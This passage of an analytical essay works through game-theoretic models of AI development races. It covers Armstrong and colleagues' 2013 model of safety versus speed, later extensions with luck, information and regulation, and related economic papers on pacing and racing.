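The safety level is therefore both the probability that a team's AI works without causing a disaster if the team wins and the amount of speed the team gives up. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, for a score of 0.3. A rival with a capability of only 0.5 can win by choosing a safety level of 0.1, for a score of 0.4, but its AI then has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

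Each team receives:

- 1 if it builds a safe AI itself
- 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster

The enmity *e* runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the two-team example at the start, each team valued the other's safe AI at 0.2, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other. They leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

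Since the winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, the winner's expected payoff is *s*, and each loser's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) times the winner's *s*. A loser's own safety level has no effect on anyone's payoff. Armstrong and colleagues explain in a footnote that a careless team whose AI causes a disaster before anyone else finishes has by definition won the race.

The model draws each team's capability independently and at random between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. A team that goes from complete safety to no precautions always gains exactly one point of score, so *µ* measures how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions. If *µ* is 1, the least capable team possible could just match the most capable one by abandoning all precautions while the other took every precaution. If *µ* is 10, doing so would close only a tenth of the gap between them.

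All the teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues derive it for three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, the solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each team chooses the safety level that gives it the best average result over the capabilities its rivals might have.

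The paper presents its results as formulas and graphs. The example below does not appear in it. The example has two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 1, so the winner's payoff is its safety level and the loser's is zero.

### When no team knows its own capability

A team in the model can be ignorant of its own capability, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. Organisations had a good idea of their resources and knowledge, but they did not know how hard AI was to build or which route would lead to it.

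Because the teams are identical, Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level *s*, which gives each of the *n* teams a 1/*n* chance of winning. To find *s*, they suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* while the others stay at *s*.

The cut improves the team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, a result Armstrong and colleagues state without proof. The cut changes the outcome only if the team would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than *ε*, so the team's capability must fall in a range of width *ε* just below the best rival's. Because capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*, the chance of this is *ε*/*µ*, however many rivals there are.

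When a team wins a race that it would have lost, it gets *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, a gain of *es*. The expected gain from the cut is therefore *εes*/*µ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss must be equal, or the team would want to move one way or the other:

*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

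Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams choose complete safety whenever *µ* is at least *en*. Since every team has the same safety level, the probability of disaster is just 1 − *s*:

- 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* is less than *en*
- 0 if *µ* is at least *en*

In the worked example, *s* is 1/2 and so is the risk of disaster. If a team cuts its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, it wins about one more race in a hundred. Each extra win is worth about 0.5, so the team gains about 0.005 per race on average. But it also loses 0.01 in each race it would have won anyway. Those are half of all races, so the average loss is also 0.005.

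This reasoning covers only tiny changes, but a calculation that is not in the paper shows that a team can't do better with a large one either. Against a rival at 0.5, a team at 0.4 wins 59.5% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.238. At 0.6 it wins 40.5% of the time, for 0.243. At 0.5 its payoff is 0.25, higher than at any other level. The same check works for any number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. They call this a ratchet effect. In the worked example, a team's best reply to a completely safe rival is a safety level of about 0.82. The rival's best reply to that is 0.70, and further replies lower the level to 0.62, 0.57, 0.54 and so on towards 0.5.

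The adjustment also works in the other direction. If both teams begin with no precautions, the best reply is a safety level of 0.33, and the next best replies are 0.44 and 0.48. A reckless rival will almost certainly cause a disaster if it wins, but a team can improve its own payoff by accepting a lower chance of winning for a much better chance of avoiding disaster if it does win. The best reply always lies between the rival's level and one half, so the only equilibrium in this example is for both teams to choose one half.

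### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability can choose its safety level accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues therefore look for a rule, *s*(*x*), that assigns a safety level to a team with capability *x*, and they assume that all teams use the same rule.

They also assume that a more capable team always scores higher, even after allowing for its precautions. Otherwise, the team would do better to destroy some of its own capability, which makes no sense. The most capable team therefore always wins. A team with capability *x* wins if all *n* − 1 rivals are less capable, which has probability (*x*/*µ*)^(*n* − 1).

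Suppose that the team cuts its safety by *ε*, which raises its score by the same amount. It then overtakes some rivals whose capability exceeds its own by more than *ε*. This is because a more capable rival is also a little safer, so its score is higher by less than the difference in capability. If safety rises with capability at the rate *s*′, scores rise at the rate 1 − *s*′, and the team overtakes every rival whose capability exceeds its own by up to *ε*/(1 − *s*′). In the worked example *s*′ is one half, so a cut of 0.01 takes a team past rivals up to 0.02 more capable.

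The chance of winning rises by that distance multiplied by the rate at which (*x*/*µ*)^(*n* − 1) increases with *x*:

*ε*(*n* − 1)*x*^(*n* − 2) / ((1 − *s*′)*µ*^(*n* − 1))

Each extra win is again worth *es*, because the rival that the team just overtakes has almost the same capability and so almost the same safety level. The cost of the cut is *ε* times the chance that the team would have won anyway, (*x*/*µ*)^(*n* − 1). When the gain equals the cost, *ε* and most of the powers cancel, leaving:

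*e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′)

The simplest candidate is a straight line, *s* = *kx*, for which *s*′ is the constant *k*. Substituting gives *e*(*n* − 1)*k* = 1 − *k*, and therefore:

*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

Any team with a capability of *en* − *e* + 1 or more chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues give this solution without saying why it is the only valid one. The equation's other solutions add a term *C*/*x*^(*en* − *e*) to the line, where *C* is a nonzero constant. These solutions are invalid because the term grows or falls without limit as *x* approaches zero, which takes the safety level outside the range from 0 to 1. Emery and colleagues rule them out by requiring the least capable team to have a safety level of zero. For two teams and no luck, their more general solution reduces to the same line.

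The winner is now the most capable team, whose capability averages *nµ*/(*n* + 1). As long as *µ* does not exceed *en* − *e* + 1, no team reaches complete safety, and the winner's average safety is that average capability divided by *en* − *e* + 1. If *µ* is larger, a disaster is possible only when every team falls short of the capability needed for complete safety. The probability that they all do is ((*en* − *e* + 1)/*µ*)^*n*, and the average risk when they do is 1/(*n* + 1). The probability of disaster is therefore:

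- 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *µ* is less than *en* − *e* + 1
- (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / ((*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) if *µ* is at least *en* − *e* + 1

In the worked example, *en* − *e* + 1 is 2, so each team's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3 and its safety averages 1/3, so the risk of disaster is 2/3. A team with a capability of 0.6 would choose a safety level of 0.30 and win 60% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.18. Lowering its safety level to 0.29 would raise its chance of winning to 62%, and raising it to 0.31 would lower that chance to 58%. Either change would reduce its expected payoff slightly, to 0.1798.

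### The same problem as an auction

When enmity is 1, this race is the same game as a first-price sealed-bid auction, though Armstrong and colleagues do not mention auctions. In such an auction, each bidder knows what the object is worth to it and submits one secret bid. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so its profit is its value minus its bid, while the losers neither pay nor receive anything.

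In the race, a team's capability *x* corresponds to a bidder's value and its score *x* − *s* corresponds to the bid, with the highest score winning. The winning bidder's profit is its value minus its bid, *x* − (*x* − *s*) = *s*, which is also the winning team's payoff in the race. Losing teams get nothing when enmity is 1. A team's safety level therefore corresponds to a bidder's profit margin, and a team that neglects safety to finish sooner is like a bidder that cuts its margin to improve its chance of winning.

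Economists have long known how to solve this auction when values are random in the way that capabilities are here. Each of *n* bidders bids (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value *x* and keeps the remaining *x*/*n* as profit if it wins. When enmity is 1, *en* − *e* + 1 equals *n*, so the race formula also gives a safety level of *x*/*n*. With two bidders, each bids half its value, just as each of the two teams in the worked example gives up half its capability to be safer.

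The match is exact only when *µ* is no larger than *n*. When *µ* is larger, some bidders would keep a profit of more than 1, but a team's safety level can't exceed 1, which represents complete safety.

The auction comparison also has to change when enmity (*e*) is below 1, because a losing team then gets 1 − *e* times the winner's payoff. It is as if each losing bidder received an extra payment worth that share of the winner's profit. Bidders would bid less because they would also gain when someone else won. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, each would bid a third of its value and keep two thirds if it won.

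Emery and colleagues compare a race without luck to an all-pay auction, in which the losers must also pay their bids. That comparison would suit a race in which every team wasted money by rushing. In the 2013 model, however, a team's own lack of precautions puts it at risk only if it wins, so a first-price auction is a closer match.

### When every team knows every capability

If the teams know all the capabilities, only the most capable team and the one just behind it matter. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. The leader can always win, because whatever safety level the runner-up chooses, the leader can choose one almost Δ higher and still have the better score.

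The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must set its own just below *s* − Δ to get ahead, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*.

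If enmity is 1 and the leader has a capability of 0.8 to the runner-up's 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, equal to the gap between them, and wins with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If the runner-up had a capability of 0.7, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.1.

### What the runner-up has to do

Armstrong and colleagues explain this case only briefly, saying that the runner-up gains too little from overtaking to justify the extra risk. That explains why the leader would not choose a safety level above Δ/*e* if it expected the runner-up to respond. But in a Nash equilibrium the leader takes the runner-up's choice as given, and if that choice were complete safety, the leader could choose complete safety too and still win. The runner-up must therefore be close enough behind to win if the leader becomes any safer.

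Emery and colleagues supply the missing value for the runner-up's safety level, (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. This is exactly Δ below the leader's level, so the two scores are equal. The model needs a rule that the leader wins ties. Without one, the leader would have no best choice, because any cut in safety that guaranteed a win could be halved and still guarantee one.

With the same capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 but an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, so both have a score of 0.2. If the leader chose more than 0.6, the runner-up would win, and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.6 to 0.15. If the leader chose less, it would still win, but with a less safe AI. The runner-up's payoff from losing is 0.3. It could win by choosing a safety level slightly below 0.3, but its payoff would then also be slightly below 0.3. If it chose a higher safety level, it would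 still lose and get 0.3. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

When enmity is 1, the formula gives the runner-up a safety level of zero, meaning the runner-up takes no precautions. This forces the leader to be reckless too, but the runner-up's own recklessness does not directly add to the danger because it does not win.

Emery and colleagues derived these values by starting with a race in which luck matters. The team with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win, and a number they call decisiveness measures how much a lead in score improves its chances. They prove that the race between two teams has exactly one equilibrium without randomised choices, however large the decisiveness. As decisiveness grows and luck matters less, the two safety levels approach Δ/*e*, or complete safety if that is lower, and (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*.

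### Other equilibria

Without luck, there are other equilibria whenever enmity is below 1, though neither paper discusses them. The leader's safety level can be anything from Δ to Δ/*e* (or 1, if that is lower), as long as the runner-up's is exactly Δ lower. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose 0.4 and the runner-up 0.1. If the leader became any safer, it would lose, and its payoff would drop to 0.05. The runner-up gets 0.2 by losing, but would get less than 0.1 by overtaking.

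In these extra equilibria, though, the runner-up can choose a safety level at which winning would be worse for it than losing. Suppose it chooses 0.1 and the leader unexpectedly chooses 0.5. The runner-up wins and gets 0.1, when it would have got 0.25 by losing. A safety level of 0.3 is never worse for it than 0.1 and is sometimes better, so 0.1 is weakly dominated. Game theorists often dismiss equilibria that rely on weakly dominated choices. Only the equilibrium at Δ/*e* avoids them, and it is also the one that remains when a small amount of luck is added to the model and then reduced to zero. Armstrong and colleagues therefore chose the most reasonable equilibrium, but it is also the safest one.

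With two teams, a *µ* of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 42% if the leader always chooses Δ/*e* (or complete safety when the gap is large enough). If the leader always chooses Δ instead, the risk is 67%, the same as with an enmity of 1. When enmity is 1, Δ and Δ/*e* are equal, so the extra equilibria disappear and the worked example has only one solution without randomised choices.

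### The risk when capabilities are public

The average risk depends on how large the gap between the top two teams is likely to be. The *n* capabilities divide the range from 0 to *µ* into *n* + 1 intervals with the same average length. The average gap between the leader and the runner-up is therefore *µ*/(*n* + 1), and the chance that it exceeds some length *d* is (1 − *d*/*µ*)^*n*.

If *µ* is less than *e*, the gap can never be large enough for complete safety. The leader's average safety is then the average gap divided by *e*, or *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

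If *µ* is larger, the gap will sometimes exceed *e*. Anything beyond *e* is wasted, because the leader is already completely safe, so the simple average overstates safety. The average waste, divided by *e*, is (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*), and the risk is higher by that amount. Anyone who prefers to calculate the risk directly, as Armstrong and colleagues do, can multiply 1 − Δ/*e* by the probability density of the gap, *n*(*µ* − Δ)^(*n* − 1)/*µ*^*n*, and integrate. The integral should stop at Δ = *e* when *µ* is larger than *e*, since 1 − Δ/*e* becomes negative beyond that point. Either way, the probability of disaster is:

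- 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* is less than *e*
- 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*) if *µ* is at least *e*

In the worked example, *µ* and *e* are both 1, so the extra term is zero. The average gap is 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3.

Setting *µ* to 4 while keeping two teams and an enmity of 1 provides a check on the formulas for a large *µ*. The risk should be zero when neither team knows any capability, 1/12 when each team knows only its own, and 11/48 when both teams know both capabilities.

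### Why two of the risks are equal

The risk in the worked example is 2/3 whether the teams know only their own capabilities or each other's as well. The auction analogy explains why. When all values are public and enmity is 1, the winning bidder pays the second-highest value, because the runner-up will bid that much. In the race, the leader's score likewise equals the runner-up's capability, which averages 1/3. When values are private, the winner bids half its value. That value averages 2/3, so the bid also averages 1/3. Economists call this result revenue equivalence, meaning that different auction rules bring the seller the same average price under conditions like these. In both cases, the winner's capability averages 2/3 and its score averages 1/3, so its safety must average 1/3.

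Individual races can still turn out very differently. A leader with a capability of 0.8 that does not know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it learned that the rival had 0.7, it would choose 0.1, and if the rival had only 0.1, it would choose 0.7. These two effects balance on average. With an enmity of 1, they balance for any number of teams, as long as *µ* is no more than 1. When *µ* is greater than 1, they no longer balance, because a leader can be so far ahead that part of its lead is wasted.

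The winner's safety also affects the teams' payoffs. Before the capabilities are drawn, each team is equally likely to win, so Bova and colleagues calculate a team's expected payoff as the winner's average safety multiplied by 1/*n* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *e*)/*n*. In the worked example, that multiplier is one half.

| What the teams know | Winner's average safety | Risk of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
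|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only their own | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Everyone's | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, no AI would cause a disaster, and each team's expected payoff would be 1/2. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to be safe, even though each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster. But when neither knows its capability, a team that trusted its rival to be completely safe could raise its payoff from 0.50 to 0.54 by lowering its safety level to 0.82. This gain is small, but it is enough to start the teams undercutting each other on safety.

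## What the 2013 model shows about rivals, hostility and information

Armstrong and colleagues concluded from their formulas that a race is safer if skill matters more than risk-taking, if the teams are less hostile to each other, and usually if there are fewer teams. It becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The conclusion about skill always holds, but the other three need qualifying. The table gives the probability of disaster in seven races, calculated from the formulas.

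| Enmity | *µ* | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

### Skill and hostility

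With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising *µ* from 1 to 2 reduces the risk from 50% to zero when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk falls from 67% to 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and from 67% to 42% when each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little about *µ*, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

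"Racing to the Precipice" describes a high *µ* as a world in which capability matters most, but *µ* measures how unequal the teams are likely to be. If every team became more capable by the same amount, their chances of winning and the risk would stay the same, so two evenly matched teams are as dangerous when both are brilliant as when both are mediocre.

Lower enmity also reduces the risk. With two teams and a *µ* of 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero when neither team knows either team's capability, from 67% to 56% when each knows only its own, and from 67% to 42% when each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

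This slogan fails in one odd case that the 2013 paper does not discuss. If *µ* is 0.5 and each of two teams knows only its own capability, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.01 lowers the risk only from 83% to 67%, even though the teams then barely care who wins. The weakest possible team almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by dropping its precautions, and even a tiny preference for winning is enough reason to drop them. A slightly stronger team would rather win than let such a reckless rival win, so it becomes less safe too, and the same reasoning applies to progressively stronger teams. If both teams knew both capabilities, the risk would be only 2%. This result is probably more a feature of the model than of real races, because it depends on the weaker team having no chance of winning by luck.

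### Why five teams can be safer than two

Adding teams never reduces the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, or when every team knows all of them. When all capabilities are known, having more teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

When each team knows only its own capability, the effect of adding teams on the risk depends on *µ*. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 18.8% to 44.4% if *µ* is 2, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% if *µ* is 4. The effect reverses at a *µ* of about 3.8.

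Armstrong and colleagues explained that only weak teams take risks in this case, and that with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. That is correct for a fixed standard of weakness, but the standard rises with the number of teams. With an enmity of 0.5, a team needs a capability of 1.5 to choose complete safety against one rival, and 3 against four. If *µ* is 4, the chance that every team falls short therefore rises from 14% with two teams to 24% with five. But the average risk in those races drops from 33% to 17%, because the best of five teams usually falls short by a smaller proportion than the best of two. The overall risk, which is the product of these two numbers, is slightly lower with five teams.

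The benefit does not last as more teams join. In the same example, the risk is 3.1% with three or four teams, 6.4% with six, 12.5% with seven and 34% with ten.

Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to merge. They thought dividing teams would be useful only in very specific situations, and someone would have to ensure that the divided teams did not remember each other's capabilities. The model treats a merger as removing one competitor. A real merger would also combine the teams' skills, which might put the merged team further ahead and let it be more careful.

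### What the teams know about capability

The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and about their own. The formulas show that the race is never safer than when nobody knows any capability, but that teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, and enmity and *µ* both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if both capabilities are public and 78% if they are private. The body of the paper acknowledges such cases.

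For two teams whose enmity *e* is at most about 0.62, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *µ* exceeds ((1 + *e*)² + *e*²)/(3*e*). This threshold is 1.67 when enmity is 0.5 and about 4.1 when enmity is 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first square as a cube, apparently by mistake. When enmity is 1, public knowledge is more dangerous once *µ* exceeds 1.

The difference in risk between private and public knowledge becomes large when teams are very unequal. If capabilities are private, a disaster requires every team to be weak, since otherwise a strong and careful team wins, whereas if they are public, it requires only that the runner-up is close behind the leader, however strong they both are. With two teams, doubling a large *µ* cuts the chance that both are weak to about a quarter, but the chance that they are close only to about half. At a *µ* of 10 and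 an enmity of 1, the risk is 1.3% with private knowledge and 9.7% with public knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when *µ* and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They warned in a footnote that secrecy could damage the trust needed for agreements. The safest case, in which teams do not know their own capabilities, is hard to preserve because teams will learn about them as they work. That leaves a choice between private and public knowledge, and the model gives no general rule for which is safer.

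### Whether this is an argument against inspections

In the 2013 model, knowledge of capability can be harmful. A treaty inspector, however, would mainly check whether a team was taking the precautions it had promised. The model does not show that such checks are dangerous, because no team in it can see another's safety level before choosing its own.

Visible precautions could even remove the risk. When both teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and that enmity is 0.5, the leader's payoff in the 2013 equilibrium is 0.6 and the runner-up's is 0.3. If the runner-up first commits to complete safety, in a way that the leader can check and the runner-up cannot undo, the leader can also be completely safe and still win. The leader's payoff then rises to 1 and the runner-up's to 0.5. A promise that the runner-up could secretly break would not have this effect, because the leader would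 have to guard against being overtaken.

Inspectors might still learn about capability while checking precautions, for example by counting a project's chips. If the treaty then collapsed, the teams would race with more knowledge than before. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, this would raise the risk from 33.3% to 41.7%. A treaty that removes all risk when it holds would still lower the overall risk if it had more than a 20% chance of holding. At a *µ* of 4, the risk would rise from 8.3% to 22.9%, and the treaty would need more than about a 64% chance of holding. The possibility of leaks is a reason to limit what inspectors learn, but it is a serious objection mainly to a treaty that is likely to fail.

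### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses its safety level once, so it can't catch up, copy a rival, respond to a rival's recklessness or become more careful when it sees that its AI is about to work. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that the outcome could come from a process that develops over time. They also suggested adding uncertain information about capability and different levels of enmity between teams, but thought the simple version was enough for useful insights.

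If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses its safety level to keep the runner-up from overtaking, so only the runner-up's enmity affects that choice. The assumption of equal enmity therefore matters less than it may seem. In the example above, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 whether its own enmity was 0.1 or 1. The best way to make such a race safer would be to reassure the runner-up.

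The model also assumes that every increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount. The results change if the first precautions slow a team only slightly and the last ones slow it much more, so that a safety level of *s* reduces speed by *s*². For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with an enmity of 1, the risk at a *µ* of 0.25 falls from 87.5% to 75%, because even reckless teams take the precautions that barely slow them. At a *µ* of 2 it rises from zero to 29%, because the last precautions now slow teams too much. If some precautions also made an AI work better, teams would take those without a treaty.

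The model also has no regulator. When *µ* and enmity are both 1 and neither of two teams knows its capability, each expects a payoff of 0.25. If a regulator could enforce a minimum safety level of 0.8, each would still win half the time but expect 0.40, so both would welcome the rule. The model leaves out the difficulty a regulator would have in measuring safety, because it reduces safety to a single number that every team knows about its own AI. The teams also have to race, so they can't agree that nobody will build the AI, which is the main possibility that advocates of a ban have in mind.

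### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues studied a race between two states in which luck affects who wins. A state that leads by *d* in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time.

Their equations imply that two equally capable teams that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. Here *m* is decisiveness and *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 1, the teams choose complete safety when *m* is 2 and a safety level of one third when *m* is 6. Without luck, they take no precautions. A team has less reason to give up safety for a small lead when the lead may not decide the race. Luck also removes the odd result that even teams that hardly care who wins take no precautions. At an enmity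 of 0.01, complete safety by both teams is an equilibrium for any decisiveness up to 100.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once *m* exceeds about 6. Even then, the difference can be small. With the same enmity and *µ* but no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% in both cases. The 2013 abstract's warning about public knowledge therefore depends on luck playing little part, as well as on high enmity or very unequal teams.

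The 2013 paper illustrates its model with four historical cases. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, hoping the United States would give up. The Americans could not tell how few missiles the Soviet Union had, believed they were far behind, and built their own as fast as they could. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the Americans knew they were close behind and hurried to catch up. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Many states that knew they were far behind the nuclear powers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

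These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap, and for most cases they describe how hard states competed rather than how many precautions they dropped. Their account of the atomic bomb is more relevant to precautions. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the United States later went ahead with its first test despite the earlier scare about igniting the atmosphere. If AGI follows this pattern, the race will become more dangerous as researchers become more certain how to win it. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress could have the same effect.

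They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. Suppose neither team knows its capability, *µ* and enmity are both 1, and there is no luck. If the winner's and loser's safety levels count equally, each team chooses 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. A team now gets only half the benefit of its own precautions when it wins, so it takes fewer. This assumption is more worrying for AI because a losing project's experiments could also get out of control. In another extension, states that mind a disaster less take more risks, and a careful state responds to such a rival by becoming less careful.

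In the 2013 model, a wide gap between the teams is always safer when capabilities are public. This is not always true in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states competing over time. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap raises the risk if the states are very hostile. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return for other discoveries from the leader, and under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the pact. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), the leader has a reason to offer this deal as long as the two are not too close in capability.

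### When a race needs regulation

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a regulator should intervene. They modelled a population of teams that develop AI either safely or unsafely and tend to copy what has worked for others. Unsafe teams are faster but may suffer a disaster.

Suppose unsafe development is twice as fast, the prize is worth 1, and payoffs are measured per unit of time. Two safe teams average 0.5 each. An unsafe team that avoids disaster gets 2 against a safe team, because it takes the whole prize in half the time. Against another unsafe team, it averages 1. A safe team gets nothing against an unsafe one. If *q* is the chance of avoiding disaster, two unsafe teams average *q* each, so both would do better being safe when the risk of disaster is above 50%. But safe development spreads through the population only if it does better against an even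 mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safe teams average 0.25 against this mix and unsafe ones average 1.5*q*, so the risk must exceed 83%.

When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 50% and 83%, teams would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives the general range as 1 − 1/*f* to 1 − 1/(3*f*), where unsafe development is *f* times as fast as safe development. Outside this range, imitation leads to the outcome the teams prefer, so on this view no regulation is necessary.

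For AGI, that conclusion is far too lax because it counts only the teams' payoffs. In the example, a 40% risk of disaster falls outside the zone, but people outside the race would be unlikely to accept leaving it unregulated. The conditions also apply only to a short race for a large prize. If the prize is 10,000 and intermediate products earn 4 per round, the prize is worth 100 per round in a 100-round race but only 0.01 per round in a million-round race. Teams in the longer race care much more about their income along the way than about finishing first.

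People who play such a game behave partly as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but more risk. According to the paper, falling behind led players to make unsafe choices, and weaker teams in the 2013 model also take fewer precautions. But the players endangered only themselves, so the experiment can't show how people would act if a mistake harmed everyone.

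### Rivals that can see each other stop

When a race unfolds over time, competitors can also use information to respond to each other's actions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Further development brings a growing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but stopping ends the risk and lets them keep earning from what they have already built.

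If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk equals the profit from advancing while its rival stands still. For example, if another month of work would raise a firm's profits by 3%, the firm would rather stop once the monthly risk of disaster reaches 3%, and it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. The firms are restrained only when judged by their own standards, since a monthly risk of 3% comes to about 31% over a year.

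If each firm takes a long time to detect that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help. When each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational, somewhat faster detection may tempt it to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping at once. Even faster detection removes this temptation.

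*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a second model by the two economists, which drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety research advances steadily at less than the firms' top speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. The firms may race, or they may pace themselves to stay within that limit.

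When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When risk is high, pacing, or keeping pace with safety research, is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium. Suppose that profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and 10% a year if both pace. Once racing carries a steady risk of more than 10% a year, both firms would earn more by pacing, but they may still be unable to stop a race that has already begun. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, though racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

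Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because a firm that can conceal its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain by cheating. The best-known conclusion of the 2013 model is the opposite, that the race is safer when teams know less about each other's capabilities. The results differ because a team in the 2013 model that learns about its rival can only adjust its own precautions, whereas firms in the newer model can make their restraint depend on their rival's. The newer model seems the better guide for two developers who expect to watch each other for years. The 2013 result still applies to the last stage of a race, when there is no time left to respond.

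### If nobody has to build it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two states the choice that the 2013 model lacks. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first state to build it. They argue that the same assumption makes the race extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to prevent its own defeat. The AI would have to improve very quickly to overpower every other military, and people are most likely to lose control of it during such rapid improvement. Whoever did control it could also overpower their own country's institutions.

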